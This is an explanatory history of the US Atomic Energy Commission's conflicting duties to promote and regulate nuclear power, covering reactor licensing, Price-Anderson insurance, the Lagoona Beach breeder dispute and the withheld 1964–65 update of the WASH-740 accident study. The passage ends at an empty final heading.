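# Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission into a promoter and a regulator of nuclear power

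## How did one agency come to both promote and regulate nuclear power?

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the United States' nuclear programmes from January 1947 to January 1975 and made the country's nuclear weapons. From 1954 it also had a dual mandate to build up a private nuclear power industry and to protect the public from that industry's hazards. Congress ended the dual mandate with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which abolished the AEC, passed its development work to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy, and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The case is relevant today because several governments ask their artificial intelligence institutes to serve both safety and national competitiveness.

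### A weapons agency with a monopoly

Congress created the AEC through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. After a long debate over whether soldiers or civilians should control the new technology, the civilians won. Under the Act, only the government could own fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that fuel bombs and reactors) and the plants that produced or used it. This monopoly had broad support, even from conservatives who usually opposed big government. The Act also mentioned peaceful uses, but Walker (1992) points out in *Containing the Atom* that these were clearly a secondary goal. Walker wrote as the NRC's historian, with full access to the files and, by his own account, no interference.

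Five commissioners headed the agency. The president appointed them for five-year terms, the Senate confirmed them, and they decided by majority vote. They set policy, and a general manager ran the staff from day to day.

Contractors did most of the AEC's work. The agency hired companies and universities to run its factories and laboratories, a practice it had inherited from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme. In 1969 the AEC had about 7,200 employees, while its contractors had some 125,000. General Electric operated the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), contracting was also the only practical way to let industry learn something about a technology that it could not legally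 own. General Electric and Westinghouse, which both learned about reactors this way, later sold most of the plants that the AEC had to license.

Congress oversaw the AEC's work through a single body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each chamber. It was established by statute, whereas most committees exist under House or Senate rules, and it was the only joint committee with the power to recommend legislation. Every bill on atomic energy went to it. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and by the early 1960s the committee was authorising the agency's entire budget. An agency in dispute with one committee can usually seek support from another, but the AEC did not have that option.

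The committee wanted reactors built soon. Chet Holifield, a California congressman who became its most forceful member, regularly attacked AEC procedures that he thought held the industry back. He also wanted reactors to be safe, but Walker finds him less inclined to say what should happen when the two goals conflicted.

### The 1954 Act

By the early 1950s the monopoly had become awkward. Utilities and manufacturers wanted access to secret reactor data, and a presidential commission had warned in 1952 that fossil fuels might run seriously short as early as 1975. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the urgency to the Cold War rather than to either of these pressures. Officials feared that Britain or, far worse, the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first. They also wanted to show that the atom had beneficial uses besides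 bombs, a case President Eisenhower made to the United Nations in December 1953.

The Joint Committee drafted a new Atomic Energy Act, which Eisenhower signed in August 1954. Private firms could now own reactors under licence, though the government kept title to the fuel for another ten years. Congress told the AEC both "to encourage widespread participation" in peaceful atomic energy and to write the rules that would protect the public.

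The AEC's dual role did not look like a contradiction, partly because few people in Congress were thinking about safety at all. Legislators argued over patents, private monopoly, and how much power the AEC's chairman should have. Mazuzan and Walker found the phrase about protecting public health and safety throughout the Act, but almost no attempt in the record to say what the dangers were. The committee reports simply asserted that, based on experience since 1946, a wider role for industry need not endanger the public. Congress left the standards to the experts. Eisenhower had asked for "minimum" regulation, and in early 1955 the AEC's general manager described the idea as "to get into the licensee's business as little as possible".

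The people who did think about safety tended to see promotion and regulation as one job. A bad accident could wreck the industry, so anyone who wanted nuclear power to grow had reason to want it safe. Excessive rules might wreck it too. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby worried that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Nearly everyone who knew enough about reactors to try to judge which rules were necessary already worked for the AEC or its contractors. When observers raised the conflict of interest soon after the Act passed, the AEC and the Joint Committee replied that there were too few qualified people to staff a second agency.

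That was a fair argument for an industry that did not yet have a commercial plant. But while safety and growth may well coincide over thirty years, the AEC had to show progress every year. In 1956 Holifield and Senator Albert Gore proposed making the agency itself build six reactors, each of a different design, because private companies were moving too slowly. The House narrowly defeated the bill, and the AEC was left under heavy pressure to produce results.

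### How a plant got its licence

The AEC's regulatory staff reviewed applications, wrote safety rules and inspected plants. It had 339 employees in 1964 and 540 in 1971, in an agency of about 7,000. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who became chairman in 1961, estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on regulation. A separate division, Reactor Development, worked on new types of reactor and also ran the research on reactor safety. The AEC tried several ways of keeping its regulators apart from its promoters, but both answered to the same five commissioners.

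A utility needed a construction permit and later an operating licence. It usually first discussed possible sites with the Atomic Energy Commission's staff. Then it filed an application built around a "preliminary hazards summary report", and the staff reviewed the site, the design, the safety systems and the company's finances. The first version was generally incomplete, so meetings and revisions followed.

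A second group, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), read the same papers. Its fifteen members, mostly from universities and national laboratories, met for about three days a month. The committee had started as an adviser on the government's own reactors. Then the AEC granted a permit for a breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, despite the committee's reservations. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee by law, requiring it to review every application and making its advice public.

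A public hearing came next. From 1962, a three-member board conducted it, with a hearing examiner as chair and two technical experts. Citizens and groups could take part as full parties, called intervenors. The staff and the company appeared on the same side, because no applicant went to a hearing while the staff opposed the permit. The commissioners could review the board's decision, and objectors could appeal to the federal courts as a last resort.

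Once the plant was nearly complete, the company filed a final report, and the staff and the ACRS repeated their reviews. This time a hearing was optional. In many cases the AEC first issued a provisional licence, which limited the reactor's power for up to eighteen months.

To get a construction permit, a company had to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk, but it did not have to finish designing the safety systems. Walker and Wellock report that AEC officials knew this policy was open to dispute but saw no other way to develop an immature technology quickly. The policy also meant that some of the hardest safety questions would come up after the company had spent most of its money.

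### Why a reactor stays dangerous after it stops

Almost all the commercial plants of the period were light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. The fuel rods are long metal tubes, known as cladding, filled with small pellets of uranium oxide. Bundles of these rods make up the core. When a neutron hits the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus can split, a process called fission, releasing heat and more neutrons that go on to split other nuclei. The water between the rods carries the heat away and slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to cause further fissions.

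In a pressurised-water reactor, the type Westinghouse sold, high pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling. That water heats a second loop of water, which turns to steam. In General Electric's boiling-water reactor, the water boils in the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine. Both types have control rods made of materials that absorb neutrons, and pushing the rods in stops fission.

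A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because the radioactive fragments left by fission, called fission products, continue to decay. Operators cannot stop this decay. The heat it produces is at first about 7 per cent of the reactor's earlier heat output. A plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, so its core still gives off about 200 megawatts just after shutdown.

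Engineers in the 1960s worried a great deal about loss-of-coolant accidents, in which a pipe breaks and the water escapes. In the worst case, the core overheats within seconds. Even if the control rods work perfectly, the fuel may melt and release the fission products that the pellets and cladding would otherwise hold. Designers therefore added emergency core cooling systems (ECCS), which flood or spray the core with water. They also enclosed the reactor in a containment building, a shell of steel, concrete, or both, meant to trap whatever got out.

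The government built its earliest reactors in remote places, where an accident would affect few people. Utilities wanted plants near their customers, and they offered containment and emergency cooling in place of distance. The ACRS chairman, Herbert Kouts, told Seaborg in 1964 that such equipment would have to be "extraordinarily reliable". But engineers could not fully test some of it, so they relied on small experiments, calculation and professional judgement. The largest plant then running in the United States was a fraction of the size of those that utilities were about to order.

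### Who would pay for a catastrophe

Neither the industry nor the AEC claimed that a disastrous accident was impossible. In 1954 Francis McCune of General Electric told the Joint Committee that the damage could exceed the assets of any contractor or insurance company. Insurers pooled their resources to offer about $60 million of cover per plant, four times the most they had ever offered another industry. That was not enough, and the president of Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, said in 1956 that his company would build its reactor but not fuel it until somebody solved the insurance problem.

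Congress solved the insurance problem with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The government added $500 million to the $60 million available from private insurers, for a total of $560 million per accident, and plant owners paid an annual fee for the federal coverage. The act also capped liability at that total, so victims would have to ask Congress to cover any further damage.

James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, picked the $500 million figure because it was the midpoint between zero and a billion dollars, not because it reflected any estimate of likely harm. Senator Clinton Anderson, who had run an insurance agency, thought Congress would balk at an unlimited commitment. An AEC study published the same year estimated worst-case property damage at $7 billion, more than twelve times the cover.

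In 1965 Congress extended the programme for ten years and arranged for the government's share to shrink as private insurance grew. In 1966 it changed the law so that, after a serious enough release of radiation, victims would not have to prove that the operator had been negligent.

The coal industry, which was losing customers to nuclear power, asked why taxpayers should insure the plants if they were as safe as the AEC maintained. Even a safe plant could need public insurance, because a very unlikely loss can still be too large for any private insurer to carry. But the arrangement was plainly a subsidy, and Walker judges that without it the nuclear industry would have grown much more slowly, if at all. It also meant that the AEC indemnified the plants whose safety it was judging. A 1956 Columbia University report for an industry association, quoted by Mazuzan and Walker, had already described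 the agency as "sponsor, participant, regulator, guardian and mediator".

### The rush of orders

When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, three power reactors were running and twelve more were planned or under construction. Most were small, and none could compete with coal on price. In 1963 General Electric offered a New Jersey utility a complete 515-megawatt plant, Oyster Creek, for a fixed $66 million. The company expected to lose money on the plant but hoped to create a market for reactors. Westinghouse followed with similar offers. The two firms lost hundreds of millions of dollars on these contracts, but utilities began to see nuclear power as a sound investment. In 1966 even the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company in coal country, ordered two reactors of 1,065 megawatts each.

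American utilities ordered seven reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Nuclear plants made up almost half of the generating capacity they bought in 1967. Philip Sporn, a former head of one of the country's largest power companies, called this surge in orders the "great bandwagon market".

The prices depended on size, because a larger plant costs less per kilowatt. The manufacturers went from designs of 500 megawatts to 800 and then 1,000, though they had operating experience only with plants of up to about 200 megawatts. They called this design by extrapolation, and they had used it for coal-fired stations since the early 1950s. By the late 1960s the biggest coal stations were having problems too. Even the Joint Committee remarked that nobody had ever scaled up conventional plants so much in a single step.

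The regulatory staff had to review all these applications. Between 1965 and 1970 the staff grew by about half, while its licensing and inspection work grew roughly sevenfold. In 1965 a review panel made up largely of industry executives and consultants had urged the AEC to cut the time for a construction permit from a year to about six months. By 1970 the average review took more than eighteen months. The AEC still approved many new plants. Oyster Creek began commercial operation in 1969, six years after it was ordered. In those six years the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts.

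## Could the AEC keep its two jobs apart inside one agency?

Ten years before the rush of orders, a dispute over a reactor near Detroit led the Joint Committee to ask whether the AEC should hand its regulatory work to a separate agency. The AEC replied that it could keep promotion and regulation apart within one agency, and it reorganized its staff several times over the next seven years to prove it.

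### The reactor at Lagoona Beach

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group led by the president of the utility Detroit Edison, applied to build a 100-megawatt breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie. Detroit and Toledo were each about thirty miles away. The plant would be a fast reactor, which has no water or other material in the core to slow the neutrons. It would use liquid sodium to carry off the heat, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

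Nobody had run anything like it on that scale. The AEC's experimental breeder in Idaho produced 1.7 megawatts of electricity. In a stable reactor, fission slows down as the core heats up, but under some conditions it sped up in the Idaho reactor. In November 1955 scientists ran an experiment to find out why, knowing that the fuel might melt. An operator misunderstood an order and used the slower of two ways to shut the reactor down. The incident lasted about two seconds, and part of the core melted.

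The ACRS reviewed the Detroit plan the following June. In a letter to the AEC's general manager, it reported "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run at Lagoona Beach without endangering the public. It also doubted that the missing data would arrive before the company wanted to start up, unless the AEC expanded its own research. The members agreed on the letter, though their levels of concern differed. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who had led the detailed review, was about 95 per cent confident that experiments would resolve the question, but he estimated that some colleagues' confidence was as low as 50 per cent. Brooks thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazard and let the commissioners decide how much risk to accept, given "the national importance of the program".

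On 28 June a House subcommittee attacked the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, because private companies were building so little. Strauss answered that the Detroit company would break ground on 8 August and that he would attend the ceremony, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, made the ACRS's warning public by reading its conclusions to the same subcommittee in support of a request for more research money.

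Senator Anderson, then chairman of the Joint Committee, asked for the whole letter. AEC officials feared that advisers would be less frank if outsiders could read their advice, so they sent him the letter but asked him to keep it confidential. Anderson sent it back. The AEC refused to give the letter to the governor of Michigan. As Mazuzan and Walker recount, the commissioners later learned that Harold Price, the head of the licensing division, had given the company a copy in June. They released the letter in October.

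By then the company had its permit, which the commissioners had approved on 1 August by three votes to one, with Murray against. They left the split vote out of the press release. Price's staff agreed with the ACRS on what the safety problems were but were more hopeful of solving them, and the company would get no operating licence until it had solved them. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit on such evidence, but said that waiting for better evidence "might delay a very important program".

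The decision was not reckless. The ACRS's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told its members afterwards that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice, because it had tied the project to further research. The secrecy is harder to defend. The dual mandate shaped Vance's argument, in which he counted the value of the programme in favour of a permit that the safety evidence alone would not have justified.

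### Five years of litigation

Three trade unions with many members in the area asked for a hearing on the permit, becoming the first intervenors in the AEC's history. Their motives were mixed. Organised labour wanted more publicly owned power and disliked the AEC's reliance on private utilities, and Anderson had personally encouraged the car workers' union to act.

The AEC did not handle the case well. In December 1956 Price warned the agency's consultants that testifying might break conflict-of-interest laws. No atomic expert testified voluntarily for the unions. The commissioners took until May 1959 to make a final decision in favour of the permit, and the company kept building in the meantime.

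The unions took the case to court, arguing that the AEC had to be as sure of a reactor's safety when it issued a construction permit as when it licensed operation. Otherwise, they said, the money already spent on the plant would create irresistible pressure to let it run. The AEC called that absurd, since the company had known from the start that it might never get a licence. A federal appeals court sided with the unions in 1960, by two votes to one.

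In June 1961 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling, seven to two. Justice William Brennan reasoned that reactor technology was changing so fast that the AEC could sensibly wait to make its definitive finding until the plant was ready to operate. He also noted that Congress had watched the AEC license reactors in two steps and had not objected. Justice William Douglas dissented, writing that once a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant".

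The Court did not decide whether the reactor was safe. Archibald Cox, who argued the government's case, told Anderson in a letter that the law gave judges no power to second-guess the AEC on safety, so the agency could make mistakes "which no one else can correct". The reactor eventually ran, and in October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

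### What Congress did and did not change

Congress had acted long before the courts finished. Anderson drafted the 1957 provisions that made the ACRS's advice public and required a public hearing on every power reactor. The AEC opposed them, but Anderson attached them to the Price-Anderson insurance bill, which the agency wanted too much to fight.

Holifield also proposed barring the AEC from licensing any reactor that the ACRS had reported against, but the House overwhelmingly rejected the idea. After 1957 the AEC had to make ACRS warnings public, though it could still license a reactor despite them.

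Anderson had also threatened to split the agency. In reply, Price and the AEC's general counsel, William Mitchell, argued for keeping it whole. They said good engineers would not want to join a small regulatory body cut off from research. The regulators relied every day on physicists, chemists and metallurgists elsewhere in the AEC, and after a split they would lose touch with a technology that was still developing. Price and Mitchell also thought that a single body should weigh safety against the benefits of a new source of energy.

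As late as 1960, the two branches that did the technical reviews of reactors had fifteen engineers and physicists between them. But a shortage of experts was only a reason to delay the split. David Toll, who studied the question for the Joint Committee in 1957, accepted the AEC's arguments for the time being and added that they would probably be weaker once commercial nuclear power had arrived. Nobody set a date for looking again. The argument about weighing safety against benefits, however, would apply no matter how large the industry grew, so anyone who accepted it had no reason to split the agency at all.

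### Rearranging the staff

Until December 1957, Price's division both licensed reactors and helped industry develop them. The AEC then replaced it with a division that only regulated, but Price still reported to the general manager, who was also in charge of reactor development.

The AEC also barred the staff who had reviewed an application from discussing the case privately with the commissioners once it had announced a hearing. This was fairer to objectors, but it meant that commissioners who wanted technical advice on a case had to get it from AEC divisions outside regulation.

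In 1959 the AEC put an assistant general manager in charge of all regulatory work. This formally raised regulation's standing, but it added another layer of management between the regulatory staff and the commissioners.

Commissioner Loren Olson, a former general counsel, proposed removing regulation from the general manager's control. He argued that the general manager had thirteen officers reporting to him and so could not give regulation the attention it needed. He also thought it wrong in principle for people with promotional duties to supervise the regulators. The general manager, Alvin Luedecke, objected that the change was premature and would duplicate staff. The commissioners sided with Olson, partly because they expected the Joint Committee to impose something worse if they did nothing. In March 1961 Price became director of regulation, reporting directly to the commissioners. In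 1963 the AEC moved the regulatory staff into a separate building.

### The debate of 1961

In the same month that Price took up his new post, two former AEC lawyers, William Berman and Lee Hydeman, published a much more radical plan. They had examined the agency's licensing records in a year-long study for the University of Michigan Law School and concluded that promotion and regulation had to be completely separated. They wanted a single administrator to run the promotional agency and a three-member board to run the regulator. When a reporter asked President Kennedy about the plan, he disagreed, saying there was a "fair balance today" between development and regulation.

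The Joint Committee's staff also thought a split was too extreme while the industry was so young. They were more concerned about who judged the evidence at hearings. The AEC's two hearing examiners were lawyers with no training in reactors, and they could not consult the agency's staff in private. Apart from the Detroit case, no outsider contested a reactor application between September 1957 and the summer of 1962, so the examiners acted as the public's advocate themselves, asking for more testimony and sending technical questions back to the ACRS. Companies complained about the delays this caused.

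The Joint Committee's staff therefore proposed a full-time licensing board inside the AEC. The president would appoint two technical experts and someone who knew how to run hearings, and the commissioners would be unable to overturn the board's decisions. Olson opposed the idea because he thought an examiner's job was to weigh the evidence on the record, which called for legal skill more than technical knowledge.

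The Joint Committee asked industry leaders and academics for their opinions and received 33 replies. Most favoured both the AEC's reorganisation and a licensing board, and few wanted a separate agency. Many replies came from utilities and manufacturers, which had reason to prefer a regulator that also promoted the industry.

The three-member boards that began work in 1962 were a compromise. They included the technical experts that the Joint Committee's staff wanted, but did not have the final say over licences.

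### The balance of money and people

When Congress was considering a bill to abolish the AEC, the Senate Committee on Government Operations compared the agency's spending on regulation with its spending on developing civilian reactors (*Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, 1974).

| Fiscal year | Reactor development and regulation combined | Regulation alone | Regulation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
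| 1969 | $239 million | $9 million | 3.8% |
| 1970 | $229 million | $12 million | 5.2% |
| 1971 | $232 million | $16 million | 6.9% |
| 1972 | $287 million | $27 million | 9.4% |
| 1973 | $335 million | $45 million | 13.4% |
| 1974 | $386 million | $54 million | 14.0% |

Developing a reactor costs far more than reviewing one, so a low share for regulation does not by itself prove neglect. But in 1969 the AEC was spending $9 million to regulate an industry with 104 plants running, planned or under construction, and its reviews were falling behind. By 1974 the number of plants had risen to 247 and the regulatory budget had grown sixfold, while spending on reactor development had risen by less than half. The government could therefore correct much of this imbalance without splitting the agency, and it had begun to do so.

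The regulators remained the smaller and weaker side of the AEC. In 1974 they had 1,400 of its 7,439 employees and one small laboratory, in an agency whose technical facilities were worth $9.7 billion. The Senate committee, which was arguing for the split, called the regulators "weak and undernourished".

The same five commissioners made the final decisions on both promotion and regulation, and a bigger budget could not change that. Olson's reform had freed the regulators from a general manager with promotional duties, but it placed them directly under the commissioners, who had promotional duties too. However separately the two staffs worked, the commissioners still had to settle disputes between them. According to Walker, the AEC gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and to promoting nuclear power. The Senate committee thought the agency needed a director of regulation because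 the commissioners were so busy with development.

The reforms also did not give the regulators control of research. In 1956 Price's staff could not run experiments on the Detroit design, and relied mainly on the company, the ACRS and the Reactor Development division for information. In 1974 the regulators still had no research programme independent of the AEC's promotional side, and could request experiments but not decide whether to fund them.

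## Why did the AEC not publish its 1964–65 estimate of the worst reactor accident?

In 1964 the AEC asked its regulatory staff to estimate the harm the worst possible reactor accident could do. The result was so alarming that the commissioners sent Congress a two-page letter with no damage figures, and one of them later told a critic that no new report existed. The working papers did not become public until 1973.

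### The first estimate

The AEC had estimated the effects of a major reactor accident once before. While Congress was preparing the Price-Anderson insurance law, the Joint Committee asked how likely such an accident was and what it might cost. The AEC passed the question to Brookhaven National Laboratory, which nine universities ran under contract. Brookhaven delivered its answer in March 1957, and it became the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known as WASH-740.

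Brookhaven's scientists assumed a reactor that produced 500 megawatts of heat, or 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter, places the imaginary reactor 30 miles upwind of a major city. In the mildest of the scientists' three cases, the containment building held. In the worst, half of the core's fission products escaped into the air under very unfavourable conditions, and the scientists estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

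The scientists were much less sure how likely such an accident was. Reactors had not been running long enough to provide useful statistics, so they asked experts to guess. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, an NRC booklet on the history of risk assessment, reports that some experts refused because giving a number would suggest that somebody could know it. The published estimates differed by a factor of ten thousand, from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per year of reactor operation.

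WASH-740 had little effect on the debate in 1957, and Congress passed the insurance law easily. Opponents of particular plants rarely mentioned the report in the early 1960s. Most of the trouble it caused the AEC came after 1964. Time magazine judged in the 1970s that its casualty figures had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, quotes Dixy Lee Ray, who became the AEC's chairman in 1973, calling the report an "albatross around our necks".

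### A casual question

The promise to update WASH-740 came out of a dispute over the insurance law, which covered only plants that the AEC licensed before August 1967. In 1963 the company about to order Oyster Creek asked whether a construction permit would qualify a plant for coverage. The AEC thought so, but asked Congress for a short amendment to remove any doubt, and the coal industry used the occasion to attack the whole scheme.

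At a 1964 hearing on the amendment, Holifield asked AEC commissioner James Ramey whether the agency would update the Brookhaven study before it asked for a longer extension. Ramey, who had moved to the AEC from the Joint Committee's staff, replied, "Yes, sir."

According to Bartel, Frank Pittman, who was in charge of the AEC's reactor research, had already warned the committee that there was not enough new research to change the result. He added that applying the same methods to bigger reactors might well produce an estimate of a bigger disaster. The committee was not satisfied, and one member reasoned that the containment buildings and safety systems on newer plants would lower the estimates.

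Clifford Beck, a physicist and the AEC's deputy director of regulation, took charge of the update, as he had of the original. He recruited a ten-member steering committee from several AEC divisions, including Reactor Development. Brookhaven agreed in July 1964 to do the technical work and hoped to finish in three months. Kenneth Downes, the engineer who had directed the 1957 study, led a team of ten scientists.

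When the steering committee first met, on 5 August, its members agreed to be as objective as possible. They also wanted to avoid two "pitfalls". Too much pessimism might make it hard to win public acceptance for nuclear energy, and too little might look like a whitewash. So they were already considering the public's reaction before Brookhaven had produced any results, which some of them expected to be good.

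### Forty-five thousand deaths

Downes took his instructions literally and defined the worst accident as the most pessimistic one "that cannot be shown false". The reactor in his scenario generated 1,000 megawatts of electricity, at least five times as much as the one in WASH-740, so it held far more radioactive material. The core melted and dropped to the bottom of the steel vessel around it, where the temperature passed 800 degrees centigrade within three hours. All the safety equipment failed, and the containment building had a large hole in it. Downes told the steering committee that under those conditions, radioactivity could spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania.

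One early calculation gave as many as 45,000 deaths. Brookhaven soon decided to leave out deaths and injuries because the figures were very uncertain and sure to provoke an emotional reaction. The scientists also declined to estimate how likely the accident was, saying they lacked the expertise and data.

AEC officials complained that a study was pointless if it left out probabilities and assumed no safety equipment worked. They had a point, because a study that assumes every safeguard fails will give similar results for well-designed and badly designed plants of the same size, so it cannot show whether the safeguards are any good. But Downes did not think he should give credit for the improvements since 1957. He said some were unproven, some made little difference, and some might not work.

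David Okrent, who represented the ACRS on the steering committee, complained that his colleagues seemed "unhappy with the catastrophic results" and were secretly hoping someone else would supply "optimistic probabilities." Beck agreed that they could not ignore the results just because they were unpleasant.

Others kept looking for a way to change the estimates. Stanley Szawlewicz, who headed a research branch in the Reactor Development division, thought that opponents of nuclear plants would quote the damage and ignore anything the AEC said about how unlikely such an accident was. He suggested that Brookhaven instead study "reasonable accidents", meaning ones that most people would still consider incredible. The steering committee never seriously considered his suggestion. William Cottrell, who coordinated safety research at Oak Ridge, told Downes that experiments there on the release of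 fission products would lower the estimates significantly. Downes looked at the new data and found that they made little difference.

Describing a milder accident could have weakened the AEC's case for public insurance. If the containment building worked as designed, so little radioactivity would leave the site that Congress might ask why the industry needed $500 million of coverage. The AEC believed that the industry would stop growing without the insurance. It therefore needed to describe an accident severe enough to justify extending Price-Anderson, but did not want the public to read the description.

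Brookhaven's experts had indicated that the worst case would be forty to one hundred times as bad as in the 1957 study. On 16 December 1964, Beck suggested writing a summary of fifteen to twenty pages, stating in general terms that the consequences would be worse but not how much worse. A second report, with the numbers but no reference to insurance, would follow some months later. Beck denied that he wanted to hide anything, since both reports would be public, but Congress might already have voted by the time the second one appeared. Some of those present seemed uneasy, but they agreed to try it.

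### One in 500

The other way to soften the estimate was to show how improbable the accident was. Beck had hired a California firm, Planning Research Corporation, to calculate the odds. American reactors had by then run for about 1,500 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a catastrophe. From that record, the firm's analysts reported with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor-year.

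To calculate a limit like this, suppose the chance of a catastrophe in any one reactor-year is *p*. The chance of 1,500 reactor-years without one is (1 − *p*)^1500, which is very close to e^(−1500*p*). That falls to 5 per cent when 1500*p* is about 3, so *p* is about one in 500. If the true risk were higher, a clean record of this length would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening.

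A risk of one in 500 would be intolerable. With 100 reactors running, it would mean a catastrophe every five years on average, and with 1,000, as Wellock points out, two a year. The firm wrote that a figure that high would raise "serious reservations about the safety of nuclear reactors".

But one in 500 was only the highest risk that fitted reasonably well with the record, and the firm's analysts believed the true risk was lower. With no catastrophes on record, the limit depended only on the number of reactor-years. Even if the true risk had been one in a billion, 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would have given the same one in 500. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the industry would have needed three million reactor-years without a catastrophe, which 100 reactors would take 30,000 years to accumulate. The limit also applied only loosely to the plants that utilities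 were about to order, because the record covered many types of reactor and its commercial plants were far smaller than the one Brookhaven was studying.

A second method combined expert judgement, failure data and diagrams of how a plant's systems fitted together. Wellock reports that it put the odds of an accident between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per reactor-year. Even at the highest odds, a reactor running since the time of the dinosaurs might have had only one accident. The regulatory staff concluded that the figures were useless.

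Beck wrote a draft on probability anyway. He argued that better knowledge, new safety equipment and more operating experience had made a disaster less likely since 1957, and he repeated one in a billion as the possible lower end of the probability. He also noted hundreds of minor incidents at plants over the previous seven years. In several cases, cracked or corroded pipes, valves, control rods and pressure vessels could have led to a serious accident.

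### From a report to a letter

By late January 1965 Brookhaven had finished its draft on the consequences of a reactor accident. The scientists described the accident and listed their assumptions but gave no damage figures. They wrote only that they had found no reason to expect less damage than in WASH-740 and that "conceivably the damages could be substantially greater". Walker calls this "understated to the point of being misleading".

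The figures were in the separate document that Brookhaven meant to publish later. They included $17 billion in damage, with significant contamination over an area of 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres. That is about two and a half times the 1957 figure for property damage, far below the multiple of forty to a hundred that Beck had heard in December. Walker reports both multiples without reconciling them, which is a reason not to put much weight on any single number from the update. Later summaries often make the numbers look firmer than they were. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, for example, attributes 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and the $17 billion to an "updated 1965 issue" of the report, but no such issue appeared.

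Beck sent the drafts to the reactor safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the nuclear industry's trade association. AEC and Brookhaven officials hoped that industry experts might know something that would soften the results. The committee's chairman, Harold Vann, asked whether the findings meant that nobody should build any more reactors. Downes said no, they meant that "complete reliance must be placed on engineered safeguards".

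The industry committee wanted the AEC to reduce the study to a few bland phrases. Beck doubted that this would work, because too many people knew how much effort Brookhaven had put into it. Vann then suggested sending the Joint Committee a short statement that the update was not finished, while other experts reviewed the drafts again. Many members of the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, wanted the AEC to abandon the study, because people had so often quoted WASH-740 out of context.

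The commissioners first heard about this on 17 March 1965, eight months after Brookhaven had started work. They worried equally about the worst-case figures setting back nuclear power and about losing Price-Anderson. Most of them liked Vann's idea of a short letter.

John Palfrey, a commissioner who had taught law at Columbia, changed his mind and wanted to publish. In 1956 he had helped write an influential report for the same trade association in favour of government insurance. The AEC was now considering whether to allow reactors in cities, which made sense only if the safety equipment was reliable, while telling Congress that the industry needed public insurance. Palfrey told his colleagues on 25 March that this amounted to calling the risk "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the companies that built and ran the reactors. He added that if the AEC also held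 back the Brookhaven reports, "we will look still worse."

In April the commissioners were still choosing between a "Short Form" of two letters and a "Long Form" that included the drafts by Beck and Brookhaven. Neither contained the damage figures. They eventually sent even less than the Short Form. After Holifield approved a draft, Seaborg sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter on 18 June 1965. He wrote that a major accident was even less likely than in 1957, though not impossible, and that its consequences could be "substantially more" than WASH-740 had shown. He concluded that both points strengthened the case for extending Price-Anderson.

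The AEC had less to fear from the coal lobby by then. That spring the two sides had reached an unwritten understanding that the AEC would stop criticising coal plants for polluting the air and the coal industry would stop attacking nuclear plants on safety. At the Joint Committee's hearings in June, the coal industry's witnesses mentioned the WASH-740 update only once, in passing. Congress then extended the insurance programme by a large majority.

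### Denying that there was a report

Up to this point the AEC had withheld figures, but what Seaborg's letter did say was accurate. The AEC's conduct then got worse. After reporters for the trade magazine *Nucleonics* got Brookhaven scientists to admit that there had been a study, Ramey telephoned the editors and persuaded them not to print anything about it. Industry groups had asked to review the finished document, and the AEC decided to tell them there would be no final report. Beck told his steering committee that the update had "not in fact, been completed", which was true only because the AEC had decided to stop.

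David Pesonen had led the successful campaign against a reactor at Bodega Bay in California. In August 1965 he asked Commissioner Palfrey for a copy of the new study, which Palfrey had mentioned in a speech the previous December. Palfrey sent him Seaborg's letter. Pesonen wrote back that this did not quite answer his question. Palfrey, who had argued for publication in March, replied that there had been a "review" of the 1957 work but that "no new report is in existence or contemplated".

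Pesonen did not believe him. In an October article in *The Nation*, he accused the AEC of abandoning or suppressing the update for the sake of public relations and the insurance bill. The AEC answered enquiries about the article by repeating what Palfrey had said.

### How the papers came out

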